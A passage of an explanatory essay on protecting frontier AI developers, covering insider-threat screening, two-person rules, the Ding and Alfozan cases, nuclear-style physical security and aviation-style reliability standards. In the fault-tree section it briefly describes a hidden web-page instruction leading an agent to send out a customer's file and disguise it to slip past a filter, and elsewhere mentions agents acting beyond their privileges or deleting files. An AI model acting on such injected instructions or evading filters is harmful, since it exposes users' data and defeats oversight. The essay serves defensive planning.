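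Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried their supervisors or colleagues before the attack. This is a weaker argument for reporting than it seems, because the study started from known saboteurs and does not show how many harmless employees had worried their colleagues in the same way.

Schouten describes a survey at a large energy organisation that asked what stops people from intervening. The main barriers were uncertainty about how to interpret what they had seen and how to respond. Respondents were also less likely to act if the colleague involved was senior or if they doubted that the report would stay confidential. An AI developer could make reporting easier with a short list of specific things to report, such as a request for weights that a project does not need, a concealed second job or an unexplained device in a meeting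 room. This duty could cover all staff and contractors, because the burden is small and the person who notices something may have no sensitive access.

### The arithmetic of rare insiders

Prediction would be difficult even with much better screening, because real insiders are so rare. Suppose five of a developer's 5,000 staff are preparing to steal from it, and its screening system flags 90 per cent of insiders and 1 per cent of everyone else.

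- Real insiders flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5, so four or five people
- Innocent employees flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 = about 50 people

Only about one in 12 of the people under suspicion is guilty. If the system catches or misses each insider independently, there is also a 41 per cent chance that it misses at least one of the five, and one missed insider may be enough for the developer to lose the weights.

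The assumptions are generous, since Schouten notes that tools which analyse employees' language or compare their behaviour with a profile are still unproven. A company would also repeat the screening every year. If each year's false alarms fell on people at random, about 245 innocent employees would come under suspicion at least once within five years.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would cut the number of innocent suspects from 50 to five, about the same as the number of guilty ones. But a developer would struggle to show that its system was that accurate, because it would have only a handful of real insiders to test it on and would not know who all of them were.

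A company can limit access to the weights without knowing who the thief is. Suppose that only 50 of the 5,000 employees can copy them. If the five insiders are spread through the company at random, the chance that at least one is in that group is about 5 per cent, and the chance that two are is about 0.1 per cent. Screening is also more manageable, because a 1 per cent false-alarm rate among 50 people produces one false alarm every two rounds on average.

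A foreign agency would try to recruit someone in the group of 50, and an employee who wanted the weights might ask for a transfer into it. The benefit is therefore smaller than estimated, because insiders would not be spread at random, but the company would know which 50 people to protect and watch most closely. The limits also apply whatever the motive, so they restrain a careless engineer, someone acting under threat, or an AI agent with the same privileges. A background check could not have identified most of these risks in advance.

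### Limiting what one person can do

Nuclear operators keep a list of the people who may enter each vital area, a part of the plant that holds its most important equipment. The list may include only people who still need access for their work, and a manager must reapprove it at least every 31 days. An AI developer could do the same for weights, checkpoints, the code behind its training methods and the rooms where executives discuss them. The monthly review matters because people change projects and tend to keep their old permissions. These limits should cover every employee, with the strictest review for the critical group.

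Under the two-person rule, no one may carry out a sensitive action alone. For nuclear weapons, the Defense Department requires two authorised people who can each recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other, so a second signature from a manager who does not understand the command is not enough. Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft also depends on the second person actually checking. At an AI company, the rule would cover copying weights out of protected storage, granting access to them, changing a limit on outgoing data and switching off security logs. It would apply to cluster administrators, the engineers who release models and the security team itself.

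A two-person rule can also fail if both people are coerced or conspire. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to cooperate to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan recount that the thieves kidnapped the managers' families and forced both to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10 per cent were conspiracies among insiders. A developer could make coercion and conspiracy harder by choosing the second approver at random, placing the two approvers in different offices and delaying large transfers long enough for someone to raise an alarm.

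Security staff need limits too. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong reviews for the people who know most about an organisation's security. At an AI company, someone outside the security team would have to hold the logs of that team's activity.

All of these measures depend on people following the rules. Staff at one Russian institute switched off a radiation detector every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, so a thief would have known which day to choose. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, because guards had grown tired of checking false alarms. Years earlier, the security contractor at the same site had told its guards in advance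 where mock attackers would strike.

AI developers could expect similar shortcuts if approval requests were constant or alarms were usually false. A surprise test would take little effort. An employee who has agreed to take part would try to copy a dummy weights file with only one approval, and a few people outside the security team would record what happens.

Controlled departure means withdrawing access when someone leaves or moves to another job. Cleared contractors also remind departing staff that they must still protect secrets. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of attacks followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. A developer could cut off access before telling someone in the critical group that they are being dismissed. When someone resigns, it could review several months of their downloads, because they chose when to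 leave and may have prepared for it. Everyone who leaves would return devices and lose their accounts, but only people with sensitive access would need the longer review.

### The Ding case at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the supercomputers that train its AI models. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence described in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The material covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google about either.

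The 2024 indictment alleged that another Google employee regularly scanned the accused engineer's badge at the office while the engineer was in China. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reported that Google noticed when he transferred another batch of files from China. Less than a week after the company asked him about it, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he soon resigned. At trial, prosecutors showed that he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left.

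In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the trade-secret convictions stood and that in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The judge also ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

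A background check on the Google engineer in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the thefts began three years later. A rule on outside work would have made his two Chinese roles a clear breach, though he was already hiding them. Better control of uploads looks like the largest missed opportunity, because he moved files to a personal account for almost a year. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so taking the material did not require a skilled spy.

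Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reported. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google had given many other people the chance to do what he did. A two-person rule for model weights would not have prevented the theft, because he took documents.

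### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case against a former OpenAI engineer concerns a different kind of secret, the conversations in meetings. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025, hid a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room around 28 September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty. According to the complaint, as reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port, and he had no permission to enter the room.

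OpenAI's security staff found the first device on 30 September. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October a camera filmed the suspect entering the room and looking behind the television, and that security staff found a second device in a bag that also held his wallet and identity documents. Prosecutors also say he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' schedules. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and reported no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

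According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors also said he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. On 19 October, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. His lawyers replied that he was about to interview for US citizenship, and later denied that he had any special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

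The indictment of 27 October was narrower than much of the publicity. It charges him with intercepting oral communications, but not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reported a court filing in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September.

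Prosecutors then told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Later that month the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quoted him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The court set his trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

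If the allegations are true, controls on weights and code would have done little to stop someone who recorded people talking. The relevant safeguards would have been a door that admits only authorised people, limits on who can see executives' schedules, and regular searches of sensitive rooms. OpenAI found the device within about two days, but prosecutors say he had been recording for weeks by then. A duty to declare contacts with foreign officials might have prompted earlier questions, but it would also have covered many innocent people with friends or relatives in government abroad.

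### An international workforce, privacy and whistleblowers

Both engineers were permanent residents of the United States, so a rule admitting only US citizens would have excluded them. It would also have excluded many honest researchers in a field that recruits worldwide. Schouten lists a citizenship requirement among the causes of staff shortages in nuclear weapons work, and warns that shortages may lead the programme to lower its standards. The rule would not have excluded Ames, Hanssen or Ivins, who were all Americans. US law also generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents over citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

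Suspicion based on origin can also do serious damage when it is wrong. The US government indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, for stealing weapons designs to share with China, but never proved the claim in court. The judge eventually apologised for Lee's treatment. Bunn and Sagan also give a counterexample, the 1984 assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. After a crackdown on Sikh separatists, she overruled officials who wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, and two of the guards killed her. The officials were responding to a specific and recent threat, which is a much stronger reason to restrict people than nationality alone. An AI developer could treat ties abroad as a possible source of pressure on an employee, offer help if someone tries to exploit those ties, and rely on the two-person rule for everyone.

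The privacy objection is strongest against the measures with the least supporting evidence. Schouten thinks screening works only if assessors can see the relevant records, including medical ones, and know how to interpret them. Few software engineers would accept this, and some might avoid treatment for depression if they thought they would lose their access as a result. Heavy monitoring can also create the resentment it is meant to detect. Limiting medical and financial checks to the critical group would reduce the harm, as would a right to appeal, which nuclear workers already have when an operator denies them access. Monitoring the weights is easier to defend because it records what people do with a protected file without examining their private lives.

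Companies could also misuse insider-threat programmes against whistleblowers. Logs that can expose a thief can also reveal who spoke to a regulator or journalist, and a company may be tempted to call both leakers. This matters in AI because employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders about weak safeguards, as some at OpenAI have done. Nuclear regulation offers a partial model because 10 CFR 50.7 forbids operators to punish workers for raising safety concerns with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

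AI developers could adopt a similar rule that bars the insider-threat team from searching for the source of a lawful report. Bunn and Sagan also give a security reason for this, arguing that organisations should reward people who find weaknesses instead of sidelining them. It would still be hard to decide how to treat an employee who copies confidential files to prove a complaint.

How much a two-person rule slows research depends mostly on how many actions need a second person. If 50 engineers each make four sensitive requests a week, and each request takes a colleague ten minutes to check, the checks take about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If all 5,000 employees needed the same approval for ordinary files, the checks would take more than 80 full-time jobs. These figures are illustrative and leave out the time spent waiting. A broad rule would also be less secure, because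 people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Bunn and Sagan quote one expert's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or do harm, and they recommend regular reviews to remove them.

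## The case for nuclear and defence standards of physical protection

Walls, alarms and guards protect against outsiders, whom insider-threat rules don't cover, and against employees who try to enter rooms their badge does not open. RAND's list of ways to gain access to a model's weights, which Nevo reprints, includes an armed break-in, a portable device left near a sensitive system, and a military takeover. Nuclear operators have a well-developed method for such threats, in which they start from a written description of the attacker and calculate whether their guards would stop that attacker in time.

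### The design basis threat

The description is called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979, and operators must be able to defend against the attacks described "with high assurance". One description covers sabotage, and another covers theft at the two US fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material. The public text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, includes hand-carried explosives, vehicle bombs on land and water, cyber attacks and help from an insider, but the exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret.

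An operator has no duty to prepare for an attack worse than the one its regulator describes, so an outdated description leaves the whole site exposed. In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed three attackers and one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The September 11 plot involved nearly 20 attackers who intended to die. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the NRC later added attackers "willing to kill or be killed" and assaults by boat, but left out attacks from the air.

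RAND's security levels also describe attackers, but by budget and staff. A developer planning a building needs to know how many people might come through the fence, what tools they would have, whether a technician inside would help them, and which attacks it is not responsible for stopping. Under 10 CFR 50.13, US nuclear operators do not have to design their plants against attacks by a foreign enemy of the United States. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable foreign states, so copying the nuclear rules would not be enough to reach it.

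### Detection, delay and response

Guards can fail because they arrive too late or because they lose the fight. The standard formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each failure:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

P(E) is the effectiveness of the protection. P(I) is the probability of interruption, meaning that enough guards arrive in time to make the attackers stop and fight before they finish. P(N) is the probability of neutralisation, meaning that the guards then capture, kill or drive off the attackers. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, rates a whole site by its most weakly protected route.

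Suppose guards need six minutes to respond, including the time to check the alarm and pass on the message. A sensor has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the intruders, and the guards have a 90 per cent chance of winning if they arrive in time. The overall chance of stopping the intruders then depends on how long the remaining barriers hold after the alarm.

| | Barriers hold for nine minutes | Barriers hold for four minutes |
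| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards arrive | Three minutes before the attackers finish | Two minutes after they finish |
| P(I) | 0.9 | 0 |
| P(N) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(E) | 0.81 | 0 |

Hiring stronger guards would not help in the four-minute case. The operator would have to move the sensor outwards, add more than two minutes of barriers after it, or station the guards closer.

Real sites have several sensors, and only those that leave the guards enough time count towards P(I). Snell (2014), also at Sandia, gives an example in which saboteurs climb a fence, blow open a door, cut through an inner wall and destroy a pump. The guards need 120 seconds. There is a 70 per cent chance of detecting the saboteurs at the wall, but by then only 105 seconds of work remain, so that chance adds nothing. The four earlier chances of detection are 10, 10, 60 and 10 per cent:

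P(I) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.71

Snell puts P(N) at 0.9 for ten guards against seven attackers, which makes the protection 64 per cent effective. With four guards, P(N) drops to 0.06, and they would almost certainly lose even if they all arrived on time.

These decimals are less exact than they look. To save time, the course calculates P(E) from a computer model of a route using a shortcut that Matter's own slides describe as "now-discredited". US nuclear sites also use detailed simulations and mock attacks to estimate how a fight would go.

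### What changes when the target is a model

A uranium thief has to carry the material out, so guards can still recover it at the gate. Someone who steals model weights may only have to get in, because if the server has a usable outside connection, they can send out a copy that guards cannot recover. The original stays in place, so the kind of stocktake that reveals missing uranium would not detect the theft.

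In the earlier nine-minute case, an intruder might need four minutes to reach the server and five to leave. Guards who arrive after six minutes would catch a uranium thief with three minutes to spare, but would reach a weight thief two minutes after copying began. A developer therefore has to detect the intruder early enough for guards to arrive before copying starts. It could also program the alarm to cut the server's outside connection. Like weight enclaves and limits on outgoing data, this would force a thief to carry the copy out on a drive, which guards at the exit could still find.

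Sabotage of a data centre resembles sabotage of a nuclear plant in that the attacker needs only to reach the equipment and damage it. Nuclear operators identify "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. A data-centre operator could identify similar sets of pumps, backup generators and network switches. Losing one pump might be harmless, but losing two and a generator might stop a training run for weeks. The public has less at stake than at a reactor, unless important services depend on the site.

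Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes a bigger worry as rivals catch up. A country with equally good models gains less by stealing one but could gain a lot by delaying its competitor, especially once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. She does not know whether the decisive delay would be days, weeks or months. She also warns of hidden sabotage that slowly makes a model worse. Physical barriers would not stop a saboteur who worked through the network or already had authorised access to the site.

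### ICD 705 and the SL5 draft

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which took effect in 2010, covers the places where US officials and contractors handle especially sensitive intelligence. These places are called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), and US intelligence agencies have detailed rules to prevent secrets from leaking out of them.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts these rules for "Red Zones", the areas that contain any system with network access to protected models or secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with sound insulation against eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they must be shielded and impossible to open. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. At least two authorised people must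 be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance, including repair technicians, needs a constant escort.

Other rules cover electronic emanations, the signals that equipment leaks through radio waves and power lines. The government calls protection against these leaks TEMPEST. The rules require radio shielding and filtered power in Red Zones and ban wireless devices there. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ordinary data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified settings.

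ICD 705 also requires guards to respond to alarms within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers and within five if they are in the open. Weights on a running server cannot be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems the better match. The barriers would then have to hold for more than five minutes after the alarm.

Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer's choice of ICD 705 rules depends on what it fears. One that mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys would need a different set from one that also fears sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, or the theft of training methods. Their chapter on facilities does not assign each rule to a threat. The purpose of each measure suggests a rough division:

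| Measure | Use against theft | Use against sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous walls and interlocking doors | Keep thieves away from servers | Keep saboteurs away from the same servers |
| Two people present | Makes secret copying harder | Makes secret tampering harder |
| Alarmed conduits for cables | Protect against tapping | Protect against cutting or tampering |
| Radio shielding and filtered power | Block leaked signals | Little direct use |
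| Sound insulation | Protects spoken secrets | Little direct use |

A developer worried about sabotage would also have to protect equipment outside the Red Zone. A SCIF is designed to prevent secrets from leaking, so its walls do little to protect a transformer in the yard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

### The Metcalf attack and the grid's rule

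The US electricity industry has a rule for protecting outdoor equipment that was prompted by an attack on the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California. On the night of 16 April 2013, someone cut underground communication cables near the substation. One or more gunmen then fired rifles at the site from outside the fence and knocked out 17 transformers. Repairs cost more than $15 million and took nearly a month. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and police never publicly identified the attackers.

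In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the power industry's standards body to write a physical security standard, and approved the result, CIP-014, later that year. Companies that own transmission lines must first work out which substations could cause widespread instability or cascading failures if attackers disabled them. An independent reviewer checks that list. The owner then studies the threats to each critical site and writes a security plan, which an outside reviewer also checks. CIP-014 sets no wall height or number of guards, and unlike the nuclear rules, it does not require every site to plan for the same attacker.

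A similar rule for AI would first identify the data centres the public could not do without. That would keep costs down, but many training centres might fall outside the rule because their loss would mainly hurt the owner. The grid standard has the same limitation. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. The outage was serious but local, and CIP-014 is aimed at failures that spread through the wider grid.

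The Metcalf attack also shows why a fence is not enough. The gunmen did their damage from outside it, so delaying people at the gate would not have prevented the damage. For a data centre, preparing for a similar attack would mean building walls that block the line of fire to cooling equipment and transformers, and keeping spare parts to shorten repairs.

### The intrusion at Y-12

In the best-known failure of physical protection at a US nuclear site, three protesters broke into Y-12 before dawn on 28 July 2012 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans, hung banners and splashed blood on the wall, but did not get inside the building.

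Sensors detected the activists. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the failures came afterwards, in poor responses to alarms, broken security equipment and confused communication. A camera that could have shown the activists had been out of service for months. Guards who heard the break-in assumed it was maintenance work, and the first officer to reach the activists did not promptly secure them. Federal officials on the site knew about the repair backlog but believed they should not tell the contractors how to do their work.

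A more detailed formula in Snell's slides helps explain what went wrong. It separates sensing movement from assessment, in which someone works out what caused the alarm. For illustration, if a sensor picks up 90 per cent of intruders but guards correctly assess only one alarm in ten, the chance of useful detection is 9 per cent. An AI developer could buy excellent sensors and get the same result if its cameras stayed broken or its guards learned to ignore false alarms.

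### Results of the mock attacks

The NRC has tested the guards at commercial nuclear plants with mock attacks since 1991, and now does so at each plant every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these tests work. Inspectors study the site, rehearse attacks on a model of it, and design scenarios around possible weaknesses with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock attack team with simulated weapons and explosives then tries to reach enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. During the exercise, a second guard force protects the plant against real attacks.

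In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the loss of a complete target set but the attackers destroy part of one. In 2023 the NRC rated 33 of 35 exercises effective, one ineffective and one indeterminate. From 2018 to 2025 it never rated more than two exercises ineffective in a year.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that a plant would defeat a real attack nine times out of ten. A plant has to staff two guard forces for an exercise, so it knows roughly when to expect one. The mock attackers also stay within the design basis threat. The NRC rated the security findings from all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 as very low in significance. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the ratings were reasonable.

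In April 2026 the commissioners voted to let operators run the exercises themselves after 2028, while the NRC chooses the target and observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that annual inspection time for the exercises will fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. The NRC will also stop rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that operators know their plants best and that both sides learn more when nobody tracks who wins. But ending the ratings will remove the simplest public measure of how well the guards perform.

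In June the NRC proposed a wider rewrite in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). It wanted to replace prescriptive rules, which it said reflected past threats, with performance-based requirements. The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let owners weaken their defences to save money. Anyone who proposes "nuclear-grade" security for AI now has to say whether they mean the old rules or the proposed ones.

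Nevo recommends much tougher tests for AI, in which government teams would attack strategically important systems every quarter. The teams would use unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. At Y-12, guards learned in advance where mock attackers would strike, which is a good reason to keep the planning of such tests away from the company being tested.

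### Attacks on data centres and AI staff

The known physical attacks on the AI industry have had little to do with stealing model weights. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside the office after a reported threat of violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The bugging case at OpenAI that autumn concerned conversations rather than weights.

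In the most destructive case, Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain during the conflict with Iran. The attacks disrupted cloud services for many customers. Fences and guards do not protect against drones, and even the updated nuclear design basis threat excluded air attacks. An operator in a region at risk would do better to keep spare capacity elsewhere and rely on the host country's air defences.

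These cases suggest that a standard written only for server rooms would miss some likely targets, including offices, executives' homes and power equipment outside the building. There are too few cases to estimate how often attacks will happen.

### Cost, location and building time

Guards are the cheaper part of physical protection. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays are included. As an illustration, keeping ten guards on duty at all times would take about 50 employees and cost $5 million a year at $100,000 each, excluding weapons and training. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and to start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do their main training.

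Some nuclear sites can avoid the cost of a full guard force. A federal rule, 10 CFR 73.100, lets a licensee rely on police or other outside armed responders if its barriers delay attackers long enough, according to a copy of the rule at CustomsMobile. The same approach could suit a data centre near a city. If police needed 15 minutes to arrive, the building would have to hold attackers for more than 15 minutes after the alarm, and the developer would have to test the police response time instead of assuming it.

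Leased sites are harder to protect because the developer may not control the walls, the cooling system or the landlord's technicians. A tenant could pay for a separate building and write escort rules into the lease, but it would lose much of the flexibility of renting. At sites abroad, the local government may control the police and may itself want the weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. A developer could keep its most valuable weights elsewhere and use such sites for less sensitive models.

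Developers have reason to start early, as the SL5 draft recommends, because construction takes time, and shielding and continuous walls are difficult to add to a finished building. But the draft does not yet settle how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that builds today could spend heavily on the wrong design, so Nevo's small pilot sites are more attractive than an immediate rebuild.

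The strongest objection to these standards is that a thief who can copy weights over a network has no reason to face guards. Even at nuclear plants, 41 of the 61 security findings in 2025 came from cybersecurity inspections, though the NRC says those programmes are still maturing. A developer with weak network security should probably fix that before it hires an armed response force. But network security does not protect electrical transformers from gunfire, and once a developer has isolated its weights from outside networks, breaking in or bribing a technician may become the easiest way to reach them.

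## The case for reliability standards from aviation and industrial safety

Some researchers want AI developers to adopt the methods that engineers have developed over decades to prevent accidental failures in aircraft, cars and chemical plants. Developers would treat a frontier model as a safety-critical product, meaning one whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage. Security measures such as guards, fences and background checks do little to prevent failures that involve no attacker, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) deleting a customer's files while tidying them.

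The main consequence of these standards is that the maker has to justify the product before anyone uses it. Software companies often release a program and repair faults as users report them, whereas an aircraft maker can't deliver an airliner until a regulator has approved the design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposed that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes traditional risk management as a useful framework for identifying, analysing and reducing safety risks. It is less clear how much a developer could prove with these methods, because engineers worked out most of them on machines whose parts they understood.

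### Hazard analysis and fault trees

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. For a chemical plant, a team may go through the design pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. An AI team could do the same for each tool an agent can use. For an email tool, the team would ask what happens if the agent sends nothing, sends too much, writes to the wrong person or attaches a private file.

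A fault tree traces one harmful event back to its causes. Engineers join causes with OR if any one of them is enough, and with AND if all of them must happen together. For rare events, they add the probabilities at an OR and multiply them at an AND, provided the causes are independent.

Suppose an agent leaks a customer's file only if it tries to send the file out and a filter fails to block the attempt. The agent tries in 3 of every 10,000 tasks because of a hidden instruction on a web page, and in 2 of every 10,000 because it misunderstands the request. The filter misses 1 in 100 attempts.

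- Attempts to send the file: 0.0003 + 0.0002 = 0.0005 per task
- Leaks: 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per task, or five in a million

At a million tasks a day, that means five leaks daily. If the company will accept only one leak every ten days, the filter can miss no more than one attempt in 5,000. The trade magazine Electronic Design calls the result of a fault tree analysis a "dependability budget" for each component, because it shows how reliable that component has to be.

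The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. That assumption is wrong if whoever wrote the hidden instruction also told the agent to disguise the file so that the filter would miss it.

### IEC 61508 and the SIL bands

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A company first works out how much risk each of these safety functions must remove. It then gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL), a band of permitted dangerous-failure rates. For functions that operate continuously or often, the bands are:

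| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

For a function needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard measures reliability by the chance that the function fails when needed. That chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and falls to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4.

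Past records can supply these failure rates for relays and sensors, which wear out. Software instead fails under conditions that its designers got wrong, and it fails the same way every time those conditions return. For software, IEC 61508 therefore sets out methods of design, coding, review and testing, with stricter recommendations at each higher SIL, so a claim that a program meets SIL 3 is mostly a claim about how it was developed.

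According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at safety integrity level (SIL) 4, while another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The 2010 edition of the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults in any software at SIL 2 or above.

### What the aviation and vehicle standards require

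DO-178C is the guidance that aviation regulators accept for software on board aircraft. Its five levels range from E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, to A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic accident. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which require a check by someone other than the person who did the work. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. DO-178C does not set a target failure rate for software.

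At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program releases a brake only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pressed a switch, testers vary one condition at a time and confirm that the result changes. This testing is expensive and would be nearly useless for a language model. The model runs much the same code on every input, so a few prompts would exercise most of the code but reveal very little about the model's behaviour, which depends on its weights.

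ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could regain control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Sudden loss of steering on a motorway would probably be rated D, for which the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ an hour. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Carmakers use a second standard, ISO 21448, for errors made by systems that work as designed, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Most of the failures that worry AI developers resemble this second kind.

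UL 4600, first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, is the best match for AI. It requires the company to write a structured argument that its product is acceptably safe, and it lists the topics the argument must cover, including machine learning. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a permitted failure rate. The company must also have the argument independently assessed and collect data from real use to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

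### How long a test would have to run

A more direct way to prove a system reliable would be to run it for a long time and count the failures. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. So if a system has run for n hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n.

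The usual target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would shorten this to 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explored whether any other evidence could close this gap. They did not think the target was excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They also noted that the airliner target excludes software faults.

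Their own calculation starts from an observer with no prior opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

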